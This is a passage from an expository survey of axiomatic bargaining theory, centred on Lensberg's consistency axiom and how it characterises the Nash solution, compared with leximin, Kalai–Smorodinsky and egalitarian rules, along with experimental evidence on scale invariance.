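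### Why imaginary parties can settle a real dispute

Nine hypothetical people affect how two real people divide 2 units because the theorem concerns rules, and a rule in Thomson's model must also specify a solution for the ring of 11. The nine take no part in the negotiation, and neither real party needs to believe in them. Each member of the ring is once the neighbour who could take everything and once the neighbour with a limit of 1.1. Since all members have the same advantages and disadvantages, the ring has an obvious solution even though the pair does not.

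A rule that gave the pair something other than (1, 1) would have to violate one of the axioms in the ring. It could treat parties in identical positions differently, which violates anonymity, or waste utility, which violates Pareto optimality, or award 1 to everyone and then change the shares of the last two when the other nine had left, which violates consistency. The imaginary parties have the same function as the imaginary outcomes in Nash's triangle, which the real parties could not reach.

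Critics of independence can still object to the departures. In the full ring, every party could receive as much as 2 in some outcome. After nine parties leave with 1 each, party 1 could still receive 2, but party 2 could receive no more than 1.1. Party 11, the neighbour against whom party 1 had the weaker role, was among those who left. Someone who thinks a party's best possible payoff should count would say party 1's relative position has improved. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives 1 to everyone in the full ring, but about 1.29 to party 1 and 0.71 to party 2 when only those two remain.

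Lensberg's theorem does not refute this view, but it shows that the view allows party 1 to sign an agreement with ten others, wait for nine of them to collect their shares, and then demand part of party 2's share, as the carpenter does in the building contract. This seems a serious defect for an arbiter whose awards take effect in stages. It matters less if everyone is paid at the same time, or if the rule will only ever apply to pairs.

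### Comparison with Nash's axioms

Lensberg's assumptions differ from Nash's in three places:

| | Nash | Lensberg |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Pareto optimality | Pareto optimality |
| Units of utility | Scale invariance | Scale invariance |
| Equal treatment | Symmetry | Anonymity |
| Link between problems | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Consistency |
| Parties covered | One pair | Every finite group from an infinite pool |

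Few people are likely to object to replacing symmetry with anonymity, since most reasons for treating parties equally also apply to problems that aren't perfectly symmetric. Replacing independence is the important change, because that was the axiom critics disputed.

Lensberg divided Nash's axioms into two kinds. Symmetry and scale invariance prevent a solution from using information that is not in the model, such as the parties' names or the units of their utility. Pareto optimality and independence require the group to choose rationally as a whole. Lensberg kept the first kind almost unchanged and replaced independence with a condition about what individual parties would accept.

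He could also replace Pareto optimality with a weaker assumption, that a party facing a problem alone takes the most it can get. Suppose a solution picked an outcome for some group that was not Pareto optimal. With free disposal, at least one member could then gain while everyone else's payoff stayed the same. Consistency requires that member to receive the same payoff in its one-party reduced problem, where it could get more, and this contradicts the assumption. So consistency and the weaker assumption together imply Pareto optimality for every group.

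Lensberg concluded that the Nash solution depends less on independence than people often think. He and Thomson later collected their results in the book *Axiomatic Theory of Bargaining with a Variable Number of Agents* (1989). Its chapter on this theorem, *Stability and the Nash solution*, is more careful, saying that consistency plays a role very similar to that of independence but has a quite different normative meaning.

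Consistency and independence both require the chosen outcome to stay the same when other options are removed. Under independence, the parties stay the same and any of the other options can be removed, including all those that party 2 would have preferred. Under consistency, some parties leave with their chosen payoffs, and the reduced problem excludes only the outcomes that would have given them anything else. Because these removals follow from honouring the departing parties' shares, consistency has a justification that independence lacks, although later work has examined how far consistency brings independence back when combined with other axioms.

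Treutlein discusses Lensberg's axiom in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies compromise between agents who cannot communicate and must each work out the same agreement alone. Each agent therefore has reason to choose a solution that the others are likely to find too, and Treutlein argues that a solution based on plausible axioms is a good candidate. He finds consistency very appealing and uses it to support the Nash solution among many parties. But his restatement refers only to one finite set of parties and its subgroups, and other solutions also satisfy the four axioms when the pool of parties is finite.

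## Which other rules are consistent, 1985 to 2015

The Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies Lensberg's four axioms. To see how much of this result comes from consistency, one can replace anonymity and scale invariance with continuity, which requires similar problems to have similar outcomes. Lensberg (1987), in *Stability and Collective Rationality*, proved that every rule satisfying the new set of axioms assigns each party a function of its own payoff and picks the outcome with the highest total. The Nash solution is one of these rules, because maximising a product of payoffs is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms.

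### The sum-of-functions theorem

Suppose there are at least three potential parties. A solution satisfies Pareto optimality, continuity and bilateral consistency if and only if there are functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, one for each potential party, such that for every group the solution maximises the sum of its members' functions:

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Each function is continuous and strictly increasing, and a party keeps the same function in every group it joins. The sum of the functions must also reach its maximum at only one point in any feasible set.

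Such a rule is consistent for the same reason as the Nash solution. Fixing some parties' payoffs only adds a constant to the sum, so the best outcome for the remaining parties does not change.

Welfare economists had long used sums of this kind to rank outcomes for a whole society. They often assume that the ranking of two outcomes should not depend on people whose own welfare is the same in both, and Gérard Debreu showed in 1960 that a continuous ranking with this property can be written as a sum. Lensberg assumes less, since a solution only has to choose one outcome for each problem and need not be based on a ranking. The theorem shows that a solution must be based on a ranking if it is consistent, Pareto optimal and continuous.

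Lensberg applies the result to his example of public organisations that each serve their own clients. If a division that is fair for society is to remain unchanged when the organisations decide separately, each must maximise its own clients' part of one common sum. It needs no information about the other organisations' clients to do this. He compares fᵢ to a standard-of-living index of the kind used in cost–benefit analysis. The theorem guarantees that no organisation would want to move away from the fair division, but not that separate decisions will reach it.

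### Why the total is a sum

To prove the other direction, Lensberg borrows a method from the theory of consumer demand, which recovers a shopper's utility function from what the shopper buys at different prices. He looks at linear problems, in which the feasible payoffs satisfy

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ c.

The parties correspond to goods, the coefficients to prices and the payoffs to the quantities bought.

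Let x be any vector of positive payoffs. In the linear problem whose solution is x, party 2 can gain a₁/a₂ for each unit that party 1 gives up. If everyone except these two leaves with their agreed payoffs, parties 1 and 2 face a linear problem with the same two coefficients, and by consistency its solution is still (x₁, x₂). The ratio a₁/a₂ therefore depends only on x₁ and x₂, so we can write it as M(x₁, x₂).

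The same is true of every other pair. Since a₁/a₂ = (a₁/a₃) × (a₃/a₂), the ratios satisfy

M(x₁, x₂) = M(x₁, x₃) × M(x₃, x₂).

Party 3's payoff appears on the right but not on the left, so its value cannot matter, and we can fix it at 1. The first factor then depends only on x₁ and the second only on x₂. Writing them as g₁(x₁) and 1/g₂(x₂) gives

M(x₁, x₂) = g₁(x₁) / g₂(x₂).

Integrating g₁ and g₂ gives the functions f₁ and f₂. If party 1 gives up a small amount, f₁ falls by g₁(x₁) times that amount. To keep f₁ + f₂ constant, party 2 must gain g₁(x₁)/g₂(x₂) times the amount, which is the rate a₁/a₂ at which the two can trade. The curve along which f₁ + f₂ is constant is therefore tangent to the edge of the feasible set at x, as it should be at a maximum.

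For the Nash solution, the slope condition a₁x₁ = a₂x₂ gives M(x₁, x₂) = x₂/x₁. This is 1/x₁ divided by 1/x₂, and the integral of 1/x is the logarithm.

The full proof must handle three complications. First, several linear problems with different slopes have the same solution at some payoffs, but Lensberg shows that these payoffs are too rare to affect the integrals. Second, a curve can touch the edge of the feasible set where the sum is smallest along that edge. Third, most bargaining problems are not linear. Lensberg handles the last two by showing that the three axioms imply independence of irrelevant alternatives.

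Independence rules out the minimum because it prevents a solution from picking x when y is available in one linear problem, and y when x is available in another. It also extends the result to feasible sets of any shape. Let z be the point with the greatest sum in such a set. Some plane separates the set from the points with a higher sum, and z is the solution of the linear problem below that plane. The original set lies inside this linear problem and contains z, so by independence its solution is also z. Nash used his triangle in the same way.

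### How consistency brings independence back

An example shows how the disputed axiom follows from the other three. Suppose a solution gives (1, 1) when two parties share 2 units of utility. Does it still give (1, 1) if party 2 can receive at most 1.1?

Add a third party that can receive at most 1, and let party 2's limit depend on what party 3 gets:

x₂ ≤ 1.1 + K(1 − x₃).

If K is very large, party 3 can remove the limit by giving up a tiny amount, so the three-party problem is almost the same as one with no limit on party 2. With no limit, party 3 receives 1 by Pareto optimality, and the other two get (1, 1) by consistency. By continuity, the outcome for large K must be close to (1, 1, 1).

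Party 2 then has less than 1.1, so the limit does not bind even if party 3 takes its full unit. By Pareto optimality, party 3 receives exactly 1. When party 3 leaves, parties 1 and 2 face the original problem with the limit of 1.1, and by consistency they keep what they had. K does not appear in that problem, so the solution cannot depend on it. But the solution must be arbitrarily close to (1, 1) for large enough K, so it is (1, 1).

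The same argument works for a limit of 1.01 or 1.001 and, by continuity, for a limit of exactly 1, where critics find independence least plausible. For pairs, the argument uses only bilateral consistency. To extend it to larger groups, Lensberg needs a longer proof that uses a fixed-point theorem.

Pareto optimality, continuity and consistency together imply independence, which weakens the claim that consistency avoids the disputed axiom. Any set of axioms that singles out the Nash solution implies independence, because the Nash solution satisfies it. Surprisingly, these three imply it even without anonymity or scale invariance. Anyone who thinks party 1 should gain when party 2's options shrink must therefore reject at least one of these three axioms.

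Each of the three conditions is necessary for the implication. A rule that gives one particular party half of its maximum and everyone else nothing is continuous and consistent, but it is wasteful, and it violates independence because the favoured party's payoff falls whenever its maximum does. Lensberg also describes an efficient and consistent rule that is not continuous. Between parties 1 and 2, it picks the Pareto optimal outcome that gives the worse-off party the least. It breaks ties by giving the better-off party the least, and breaks any remaining tie against party 1. If the constraint is x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, this rule picks (0, 2). If the constraint tightens to 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, it picks (1, 0), which violates independence because (0, 2) is still feasible.

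Lensberg's theorem about the Nash solution does not assume continuity, so its proof does not use this argument. But a critic of independence would hardly want to defend the rules that continuity excludes.

Lensberg suggests that ranking outcomes and bilateral consistency are connected because both break a large problem into pairs. If a rule ranks outcomes, its choice must beat every other feasible outcome in pairwise comparisons. If a rule is bilaterally consistent, its choice must survive every comparison between two parties. Neither requirement directly implies the other.

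Consistency still gives a new reason to accept independence of irrelevant alternatives to anyone who has no firm view on it but thinks the arbiter in the building contract should not reverse the award. Someone who firmly rejects independence can instead conclude that consistency is too strong a requirement.

### From many functions to the logarithm

The three axioms allow some very unequal rules. In one of Lensberg's examples, party 1's function is eˣ, while the other parties' functions are small multiples of the logarithm, with ½ log x for party 2. If the feasible set for these two is a quarter-circle of radius r, the rule gives them about (0.35, 0.35) when r is 0.5 and (0.90, 0.43) when r is 1, so both gain at first. When r is 5, party 1 receives almost 5 and party 2 only 0.13, and party 2's payoff falls towards zero as r keeps growing. Lensberg calls party 1 an eventual dictator because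 it ends up with nearly the most it could get when everyone's opportunities keep expanding in the same proportion.

Symmetry excludes such rules. When two parties divide a fixed total one for one, symmetry requires equal payoffs for every total, so their functions must have the same slope everywhere. All parties then have the same function f.

Homogeneity excludes them too. This axiom requires that if every feasible payoff doubles, or changes by any other common factor, the outcome changes by the same factor. Doubling every payoff does not affect the rate at which two parties can trade, so

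f₁′(2x₁) / f₂′(2x₂) = f₁′(x₁) / f₂′(x₂),

where f′ is the slope of f. This can hold for every factor only if the slopes are powers of x. With symmetry as well, the possible functions are

f(x) = −x^(−ρ)/ρ for ρ > −1 other than 0, and f(x) = log x for ρ = 0.

A higher ρ gives more weight to whoever has less. In the earlier example with a shared resource, parties 1 and 2 had 4 units between them, and their payoffs satisfied x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 4. The outcomes are:

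| ρ | Function | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| close to −1 | almost x | close to (4, 0) |
| −½ | 2√x | (2.67, 0.67) |
| 0 | log x | (2, 1) |
| 1 | −1/x | (1.66, 1.17) |
| very large | | close to (1.33, 1.33) |

The family's two limiting cases are the utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of utilities, and the rule that counts only the worst-off party. Neither belongs to the family, because the utilitarian rule can leave ties and no continuous function gives absolute priority to the worst-off.

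Scale invariance is stricter than homogeneity because it allows a separate change of unit for each party. Suppose we count party 2's utility in half-units, so its numbers double. The constraint becomes x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, so every symmetric and efficient rule gives 2 to each party. In the old units this is (2, 1), which only the logarithm gave before the change.

In the general case, if party 1's numbers double and nobody else's change, party 1 must give up twice as many of the new units for party 2 to gain the same amount. The slope of party 1's function must therefore satisfy f₁′(2x₁) = ½f₁′(x₁), and likewise for every other scaling factor. This means f₁′ must be a multiple of 1/x₁, so f₁ is a multiple of the logarithm. The multiples can differ between parties, which gives the weighted Nash solutions. Requiring symmetry leaves only the Nash solution.

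### Three rivals

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives every party the same fraction of its maximum, is not consistent. Suppose three parties share one unit, but party 1 can receive at most one half:

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ ½.

The maxima are ½, 1 and 1, so the rule gives each party 40 per cent of its maximum, for payoffs of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). If party 3 leaves with 0.4, the others have 0.6 to share. Party 1's maximum is still ½, but party 2's has fallen from 1 to 0.6, so the rule now gives them about 0.27 and 0.33. Party 3's departure alone therefore moves 0.07 from party 2 to party 1. The Nash solution gives each of the three parties a third, and parties 1 and 2 still get a third each after party 3 leaves.

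With three or more parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can also be wasteful. Suppose the parties can have (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) or any lottery between them. Each party's maximum is 1, and the highest fraction of it that all three can get is one half, so the rule gives (½, ½, ½). But a coin toss between the two outcomes gives (½, 1, ½), which is better for party 2 and no worse for the others.

The egalitarian rule gives every party the same payoff and makes it as high as possible. It is not always consistent. Suppose party 1 can receive up to 1 and parties 2 and 3 up to 2 each, whatever the others get. The rule gives (1, 1, 1), but if party 1 leaves with its payoff, the rule raises the payoffs of parties 2 and 3 to 2 each. This happens because party 1's limit held the other two at 1, even though they could have received more without reducing party 1's payoff. Thomson notes that the egalitarian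 rule is consistent on problems where its outcome is Pareto optimal.

The leximin rule removes the waste by making the worst-off party as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. One can compute it by raising all payoffs together until some parties can gain no more, fixing those parties' payoffs, and continuing with the rest. On the box, this gives (1, 2, 2). When party 1 leaves, parties 2 and 3 still get 2 each. In general, leximin is consistent because its ranking of two outcomes does not depend on parties who get the same payoff in both.

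### Leximin and individual monotonicity

Lensberg proved that leximin is the only solution that satisfies Pareto optimality, anonymity, consistency and individual monotonicity. Individual monotonicity requires that a party not lose when the feasible set grows while the payoffs available to the other parties remain the same. His theorem for the Nash solution uses scale invariance instead of individual monotonicity.

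The Nash solution violates this requirement. Suppose two parties can have (1, 1), (1.5, 0), any lottery between them, or less. The product is largest at (1, 1). Now enlarge the set to all payoffs with

x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3 and x₁ ≤ 1.5.

Party 1's maximum is still 1.5, while party 2's has risen from 1 to 1.5. Yet the product is now largest at (1.5, 0.75), so party 2 loses a quarter of its payoff. The Nash solution shifts in party 1's favor because party 1 can now gain a lot while party 2 loses little. Leximin gives (1, 1) in both problems.

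The proof that leximin is the only such rule begins with the ring of identical bargains from Lensberg's first theorem. The ring argument shows that two parties get equal payoffs whenever they can trade utility one for one around the equal division, and it does not need scale invariance. Monotonicity then settles problems where the rate of trade is different.

In the larger problem above, suppose a rule that satisfies the four axioms gave party 2 less than 1. By monotonicity, party 2 would also get less than 1 in the smaller problem, where the outcome might be (1.2, 0.6), for a total of 1.8. If every outcome with a higher total is removed, the parties can trade one for one around (0.9, 0.9), so by the ring argument each gets 0.9. Putting the removed outcomes back does not change either party's maximum, so by monotonicity neither party can lose. But party 2 would fall from 0.9 to 0.6, which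 is a contradiction. A comparison with a symmetric problem shows that party 1 cannot get less than 1 either, so the outcome must be (1, 1).

Haruo Imai (1983) had characterised leximin similarly, using independence instead of consistency. The two axioms are therefore interchangeable in characterising both leximin and the Nash solution.

Leximin has a practical drawback: it is not continuous. If party 1 can have up to 2 and party 2 up to 1, whatever the other gets, leximin gives (2, 1). Suppose a more careful measurement shows that party 2's limit falls evenly from 1 when party 1 gets nothing to 0.99 when party 1 gets 2. Leximin then gives each party about 0.995, so an error of one per cent roughly halves party 1's payoff. Lensberg remarks that anyone using leximin for cost–benefit analysis might worry about the quality of the data.

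In *Truncated Leximin solutions* (2016), the economist Bram Driesen dropped Pareto optimality from Lensberg's characterisation. He proved that the other three axioms allow exactly those rules that give each party its leximin payoff or a fixed ceiling, whichever is lower. With a ceiling of 1, such a rule gives (1, 1, 1) on the box, as the egalitarian rule does, but it is consistent because the ceiling still applies after party 1 leaves. Because the three axioms allow so many rules besides leximin, Driesen questions whether leximin is appropriate for negotiations without an arbitrator, where an efficient outcome is not assured.

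### Changing the test to suit the rivals

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule fails the consistency test because, when a party leaves, the remaining parties' maximum payoffs can fall by different proportions. Some economists have responded by changing the test.

Peters, Tijs and Zarzuelo (1994) build the reduced problem from all the payoffs that the remaining parties could have had in the original problem, rather than holding the departing parties' payoffs fixed. They shrink this set evenly until the agreed payoffs lie on its edge. In the example where three parties share one unit, parties 1 and 2 could originally have had any payoffs with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ ½. Multiplying these payoffs by 0.6 gives the set x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.6 and x₁ ≤ 0.3. The maxima are now 0.3 and 0.6, still in the ratio of one to two, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives (0.2, 0.4), as before.

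The Nash solution fails this test. In the problem with lotteries between (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), it gives (½, 1, ½). Parties 1 and 2 could originally have had 1 each, so their options form the unit square. The point (½, 1) is on the edge of this square, so the square does not need to be shrunk, but its Nash solution is (1, 1).

The altered test is hard to justify by the story of parties who leave with their shares. After party 3 has taken 0.4, party 1 could receive ½, but the altered problem allows it only 0.3. The test compares the parties' relative strength in the original negotiation, which matters to a supporter of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but it gives an arbiter little guidance when the carpenter asks to reopen the contract.

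Driesen (2016), in *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*, keeps the ordinary reduced problem but applies the consistency test in fewer cases. His axiom, conditional consistency, requires a pair to keep its payoffs only if the departures have changed both parties' maxima by the same proportion. In the example, party 1's maximum stays at ½ while party 2's falls to 0.6, so the test does not apply to them. When party 1 leaves with 0.2, the maxima of parties 2 and 3 both fall from 1 to 0.8, so the test applies, and the rule still gives them 0.4 each.

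Driesen starts from Luce and Raiffa's view that bargainers' aspirations influence what they will accept. In Harsanyi's test, a party judges a deal by what it could win from one opponent alone. But if that opponent's aspirations are lower in this reduced problem than in the full one, what it concedes there is poor evidence of what it would concede in the full negotiation. The inference is sound only if the parties' relative aspirations are the same in both problems.

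He combines conditional consistency with Pareto optimality, scale invariance, individual monotonicity and two weaker conditions. One guarantees every party a positive gain, and the other is independence restricted to cases in which no party's maximum changes. The rules that satisfy all six axioms work like leximin, but they measure each party's payoff as a fraction of its maximum and may raise the parties' fractions at different fixed rates. If the rates are equal, the rule is one that Imai had studied, an efficient version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

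Like these rules, the Nash solution satisfies conditional consistency, since it satisfies ordinary consistency, which is stronger. It is excluded from Driesen's theorem because it violates individual monotonicity. Driesen objects to ordinary consistency only when the problem is treated as a real negotiation in which aspirations matter, and he accepts that the axiom may be reasonable for other purposes.

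### Experiments on scale invariance

The Nash and leximin solutions both satisfy the ordinary consistency axiom, so consistency gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The choice depends on whether the outcome should reflect comparisons between the parties' gains. Leximin is based on such comparisons, whereas the Nash solution satisfies scale invariance, which rules them out. Several experiments have tested whether people compare gains when they bargain.

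Nydegger and Owen studied ten pairs of students in each of three conditions, in a design that Roth and Malouf (1982) describe in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*. The students in each pair sat at a table, knew all the payoffs and would get nothing if they failed to agree. In the first condition they divided a dollar, and all ten pairs split it equally. In the second, one student could receive at most 60 cents, but all ten pairs still agreed on 50 cents each, as independence requires. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would have given 62.5 and 37.5 cents.

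In the third condition, the students divided 60 poker chips, each worth one cent to one student and two cents to the other. If money measures utility, this condition is the same as the first except for the units, and the Nash solution gives each student 30 chips, worth 30 and 60 cents. All ten pairs instead chose 40 and 20 chips, so each student received 40 cents. Leximin, applied to cents, predicts the outcome in all three conditions.

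This result depends on treating money as utility. Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, avoided the assumption by having people bargain over lottery tickets. A player who obtained 40 per cent of the tickets had a 40 per cent chance of winning a personal prize, and otherwise received nothing. Since there were only two possible outcomes, the units can be set so that winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0. The player's expected utility is then the chance of winning, whatever the player's attitude to risk. Changing the size of the prize changes only the unit.

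Each player bargained in four games against different, anonymous opponents through computer terminals. In games 1 and 2 both prizes were $1. In games 3 and 4 player 1's prize was $1.25 and player 2's was $3.75. In games 2 and 4 player 2 could receive at most 60 per cent of the tickets. The Nash solution predicts an equal split of the tickets in every game, while equal expected winnings in games 3 and 4 would require a split of 75 to 25. Some players knew both prizes and others only their own. The average differences between the two players' shares, in percentage points, were:

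| Players knew | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both prizes (11 pairs) | 0 | 1.9 | 34.6 | 21.6 |
| Only their own (8 pairs) | 0 | −1.3 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

When players knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize received more tickets, but not enough to equalise their expected winnings, which would have taken a difference of 50 points. Results in these games varied widely between pairs, with standard deviations of about 20 points. Nydegger and Owen's pairs had all agreed on exactly the same terms, which Roth and Malouf thought might be because they bargained face to face.

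When players knew only their own prizes, the outcomes were close to the Nash solution. This seems to support scale invariance, but the players might simply have split whatever they were bargaining over equally. Roth and Malouf (1982) ran an experiment to separate these explanations and found systematic violations of scale invariance even when players had only partial information. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then separated the effects of what each bargainer knows.

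Scale invariance fails as a description because the model leaves out facts that people consider relevant. As Roth and Malouf point out, a theory that uses only utilities leaves out more than the units. A $1.25 prize and a $3.75 prize are the same in such a theory once both have a utility of 1, but the players distinguished between them when they could. The experiments therefore do not show that bargainers care about arbitrary units.

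The results do not confirm leximin either, because it makes no prediction until someone decides which gains to compare. Applied to chances of winning, it predicts an equal split of the tickets, as the Nash solution does. Applied to expected dollars, it predicts a split of 75 to 25. In *Truncated Leximin solutions*, Driesen treats Nydegger and Owen's results as evidence that bargainers do compare utilities, and he adds that people who make concessions in turn probably judge how much the other side loses with each concession. That is plausible when the gains are sums of money that both sides can see. But an arbiter whose parties value quite different things has no such common measure, and leximin cannot be applied without one.

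## How far the theorem depends on its assumptions, 1985 to 2020

Besides its four axioms, Lensberg's theorem assumes that there are infinitely many potential parties, that feasible sets are convex and that a rule picks exactly one outcome for each problem. One of the axioms, Pareto optimality, may be too much to expect of real negotiators. Some of these assumptions turn out to be nearly dispensable, but the theorem depends heavily on others.

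### A finite pool of parties

The proof for an infinite pool adds parties without limit, so one might hope that a cleverer proof could manage with a fixed number. Lensberg showed that it could not, using a problem for three parties. They can have (1, 1, 1), (1.5, 1.5, 0), any lottery between the two, or less. Parties 1 and 2 always do equally well on the line between these outcomes, and for each unit that both of them gain, party 3 loses two. The payoffs along the line are (1 + t/2, 1 + t/2, 1 − t), with t between 0 and 1, and their product

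(1 + t/2)²(1 − t)

falls as t rises. The Nash solution is therefore (1, 1, 1).

At the midpoint of the line, (1.25, 1.25, 0.5), the product is only about 0.78. Yet no pair that uses Nash's rule would change its payoffs there:

| Remaining parties | Payoff held fixed | Best they can still do | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | x₃ = 0.5 | 1.25 each | (1.25, 1.25) |
| 1 and 3 | x₂ = 1.25 | (1.25, 0.5), (1.5, 0) or a lottery | (1.25, 0.5) |
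| 2 and 3 | x₁ = 1.25 | (1.25, 0.5), (1.5, 0) or a lottery | (1.25, 0.5) |

A single remaining party has no reason to object either, because nobody can gain while the other two payoffs stay the same. The same reasoning applies at every point on the line. At the far end, where party 3 gets nothing, the reduced problems that include party 3 are not proper bargaining problems, so the test does not apply to them.

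Party 3 needs concessions from parties 1 and 2 at the same time. If either of them keeps 1.25, a concession by the other does not help party 3.

Lensberg's alternative rule picks the midpoint in this problem and the corresponding point in any problem that differs only in the parties' names or units. In every other problem it picks the Nash solution. The rule is anonymous and scale invariant by construction, the midpoint is Pareto optimal, and the table shows that the rule is consistent. With only three potential parties, no fourth party can leave and produce this problem, so consistency imposes no further condition on it.

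A similar example exists for any finite pool of n parties if the second outcome gives one party nothing and each of the others 1 + 1/(n − 1). With a pool of two parties, consistency excludes almost nothing, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies all four axioms.

Part of the result still holds when the pool of parties is finite. The ring of identical bargains still determines the outcome for any pair whose frontier is straight far enough around the Nash point that the pool has enough parties to complete the ring. Lensberg's alternative rule differs from Nash's only when the whole pool bargains together. But that is the important case for anyone who applies the theorem to one fixed set of parties, as Treutlein does, because they want to know what all the parties would agree to together.

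### Agreements that pass every pairwise test

The same example shows that checking an outcome pair by pair cannot always identify the Nash solution. A rule is conversely consistent if it selects every outcome that agrees with the rule's choice in each two-party reduced problem. Every point on Lensberg's line agrees with Nash's rule in this way, but the rule selects only (1, 1, 1), so it is not conversely consistent.

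Thomson finds converse consistency less compelling as a principle than consistency, but useful for computation. If a rule is conversely consistent, one can check an agreement among ten parties by solving 45 two-party problems, which are usually easier. An arbiter who used this method with Nash's rule could mistakenly approve (1.25, 1.25, 0.5).

The Nash solution fails to be conversely consistent only where the frontier has a ridge or a corner, as it does along Lensberg's line. When the boundary of the feasible set is smooth, the solution is conversely consistent, as the comparison of tangent planes in Harsanyi's theorem suggests.

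Thomson describes another way to see the problem in *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity*. For each possible payoff to party 1, the pairwise rule gives a division of what is left between the other two. These outcomes form a path. Doing the same for parties 2 and 3 gives two more paths, and an outcome that passes every pairwise test must lie on all three. If the paths meet at a single point, the pairwise rule determines the outcome.

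In Thomson's example, the parties can have (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) or any lottery between them, so parties 1 and 3 have identical interests and party 2 has opposite ones. The Nash solution is (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), but all three paths contain the whole line from (½, ½, ½) to (1, 0, 1). Party 2's payoff can therefore be anything from a half down to almost nothing and still pass the pairwise tests.

The egalitarian rule, which gives everyone the highest equal payoff, never has this problem. If every pair passes its test, all payoffs must be equal. They must also be as high as possible, because if everyone could gain, some pair could gain while the others' payoffs stayed the same.

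Chun (2002), in *The Converse Consistency Principle in Bargaining*, characterised the egalitarian rule by converse consistency, symmetry, continuity and weak Pareto optimality, plus either a weak form of consistency or a condition on the arrival of new parties. Weak Pareto optimality excludes an outcome only if every party could do better at once. When Chun required full Pareto optimality instead, various combinations of axioms could not be satisfied.

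Chun (2020), in *Some Impossibility Results on the Converse Consistency Principle in Bargaining*, proved two more such results. No rule satisfies converse consistency and Pareto optimality together with either Nash's independence axiom or individual monotonicity. The result for independence rules out not only the Nash solution but every efficient rule that satisfies independence, however it treats units or names. Chun's earlier paper also shows that converse consistency helps to characterise the Nash solution if the axiom is applied only where the frontier is smooth at the outcome.

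### Continuity

Lensberg's alternative rule has the obvious flaw that a small change in the problem can greatly change the payoffs. If a more careful measurement shows that party 3 would receive 0.01 in the second outcome instead of zero, the new problem is no longer a relabelled or rescaled copy of the old one. The rule then selects the Nash solution, about (1.003, 1.003, 0.993), which almost doubles party 3's payoff.

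Requiring continuity rules out such jumps and makes the infinite pool unnecessary. Lensberg proved that with at least three potential parties, only the Nash solution satisfies Pareto optimality, anonymity, scale invariance, continuity and bilateral consistency. Symmetry can replace anonymity. Three is the minimum because with only two potential parties, no pair remains after someone leaves.

The ring construction uses nine additional parties to settle the problem in which two parties share 2 units and party 2 can receive at most 1.1. With continuity, one additional party is enough. The proof is the same as the earlier derivation of independence from consistency and continuity, in which party 2's limit is 1.1 + K(1 − x₃) and K grows without bound. That derivation started from a rule that gives (1, 1) when party 2 has no limit. Symmetry and Pareto optimality now guarantee this, so the rule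 must also give (1, 1) with the limit.

If the frontier has a corner at the Nash point, one can approximate the problem by others whose frontiers have short straight stretches and use continuity again. Harsanyi's theorem, which also requires continuity, then extends the result from pairs to larger groups. Continuity, a single technical axiom, therefore replaces the assumption of an unlimited supply of parties.

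The usual continuity axiom, however, fits awkwardly with consistency, which involves slices of feasible sets. The axiom uses the Hausdorff distance between two feasible sets, which is the farthest that any point in either set is from the nearest point in the other. Two sets can be very close in this sense even though some of their slices are far apart.

In the limiting argument, when x₃ = 1, party 2 can receive at most 1.1 for every finite K, but it can receive 2 in the limiting problem. The three-party problems converge, but the two-party problems that remain after party 3 leaves do not converge to the two-party problem in the limit. Consistency concerns these smaller problems, so under an axiom that ignores them, two situations may count as nearly alike even though they differ greatly for the parties who remain.

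In *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity*, Thomson advocates a weaker continuity axiom that he considers a better conceptual match for consistency. It requires the outcomes to converge only if the reduced problems along the sequence are well defined. He proves that the Nash solution is still the only rule that satisfies all the axioms when the pool is bounded. This strengthens the finite-pool result, because a defender of consistency no longer has to accept the usual form of continuity.

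### Agreements that waste something

Negotiators without an arbitrator may delay or conceal what they want, and so miss gains that everyone could have shared, which violates Pareto optimality. Given consistency, Pareto optimality follows from the assumption that a party on its own takes the most it can get.

Lensberg and Thomson (1988), in *Characterizing the Nash bargaining solution without Pareto-Optimality*, dropped efficiency. This allows only one additional rule, the disagreement solution, which gives every party zero in every problem. It satisfies the remaining axioms because changing the names or units leaves a list of zeros unchanged, and when some parties leave with nothing, the others still get nothing.

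No compromise between the two rules satisfies the axioms. For example, a rule might give each party half of its Nash payoff. If three parties share 3 units, each receives 0.5. When one leaves with 0.5, the other two have 2.5 units to share, and the rule gives them 0.625 each. They recover part of the waste because the third party left, which violates consistency.

Driesen points out that requiring every party to gain something excludes the disagreement solution, so consistency gives a characterisation of Nash's rule without an efficiency axiom. Roth had found the same for Nash's original axioms. More generally, Driesen suggests that a solution is robust to inefficiency if removing Pareto optimality admits only a few implausible rules, whereas a large new family suggests that the characterisation depended heavily on efficiency.

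By this standard the Nash solution does better than leximin. Without Pareto optimality, the axioms for leximin admit every rule that caps payoffs at a fixed level. Scale invariance rules out such caps in Nash's case, because a cap of 1 represents a different payoff after a change of units. The result implies that if real negotiators sometimes waste part of the gains and sometimes do not, they must be violating one of the other axioms. It does not make inefficient bargaining more likely to end at the Nash point.

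### Outcomes that the parties cannot mix

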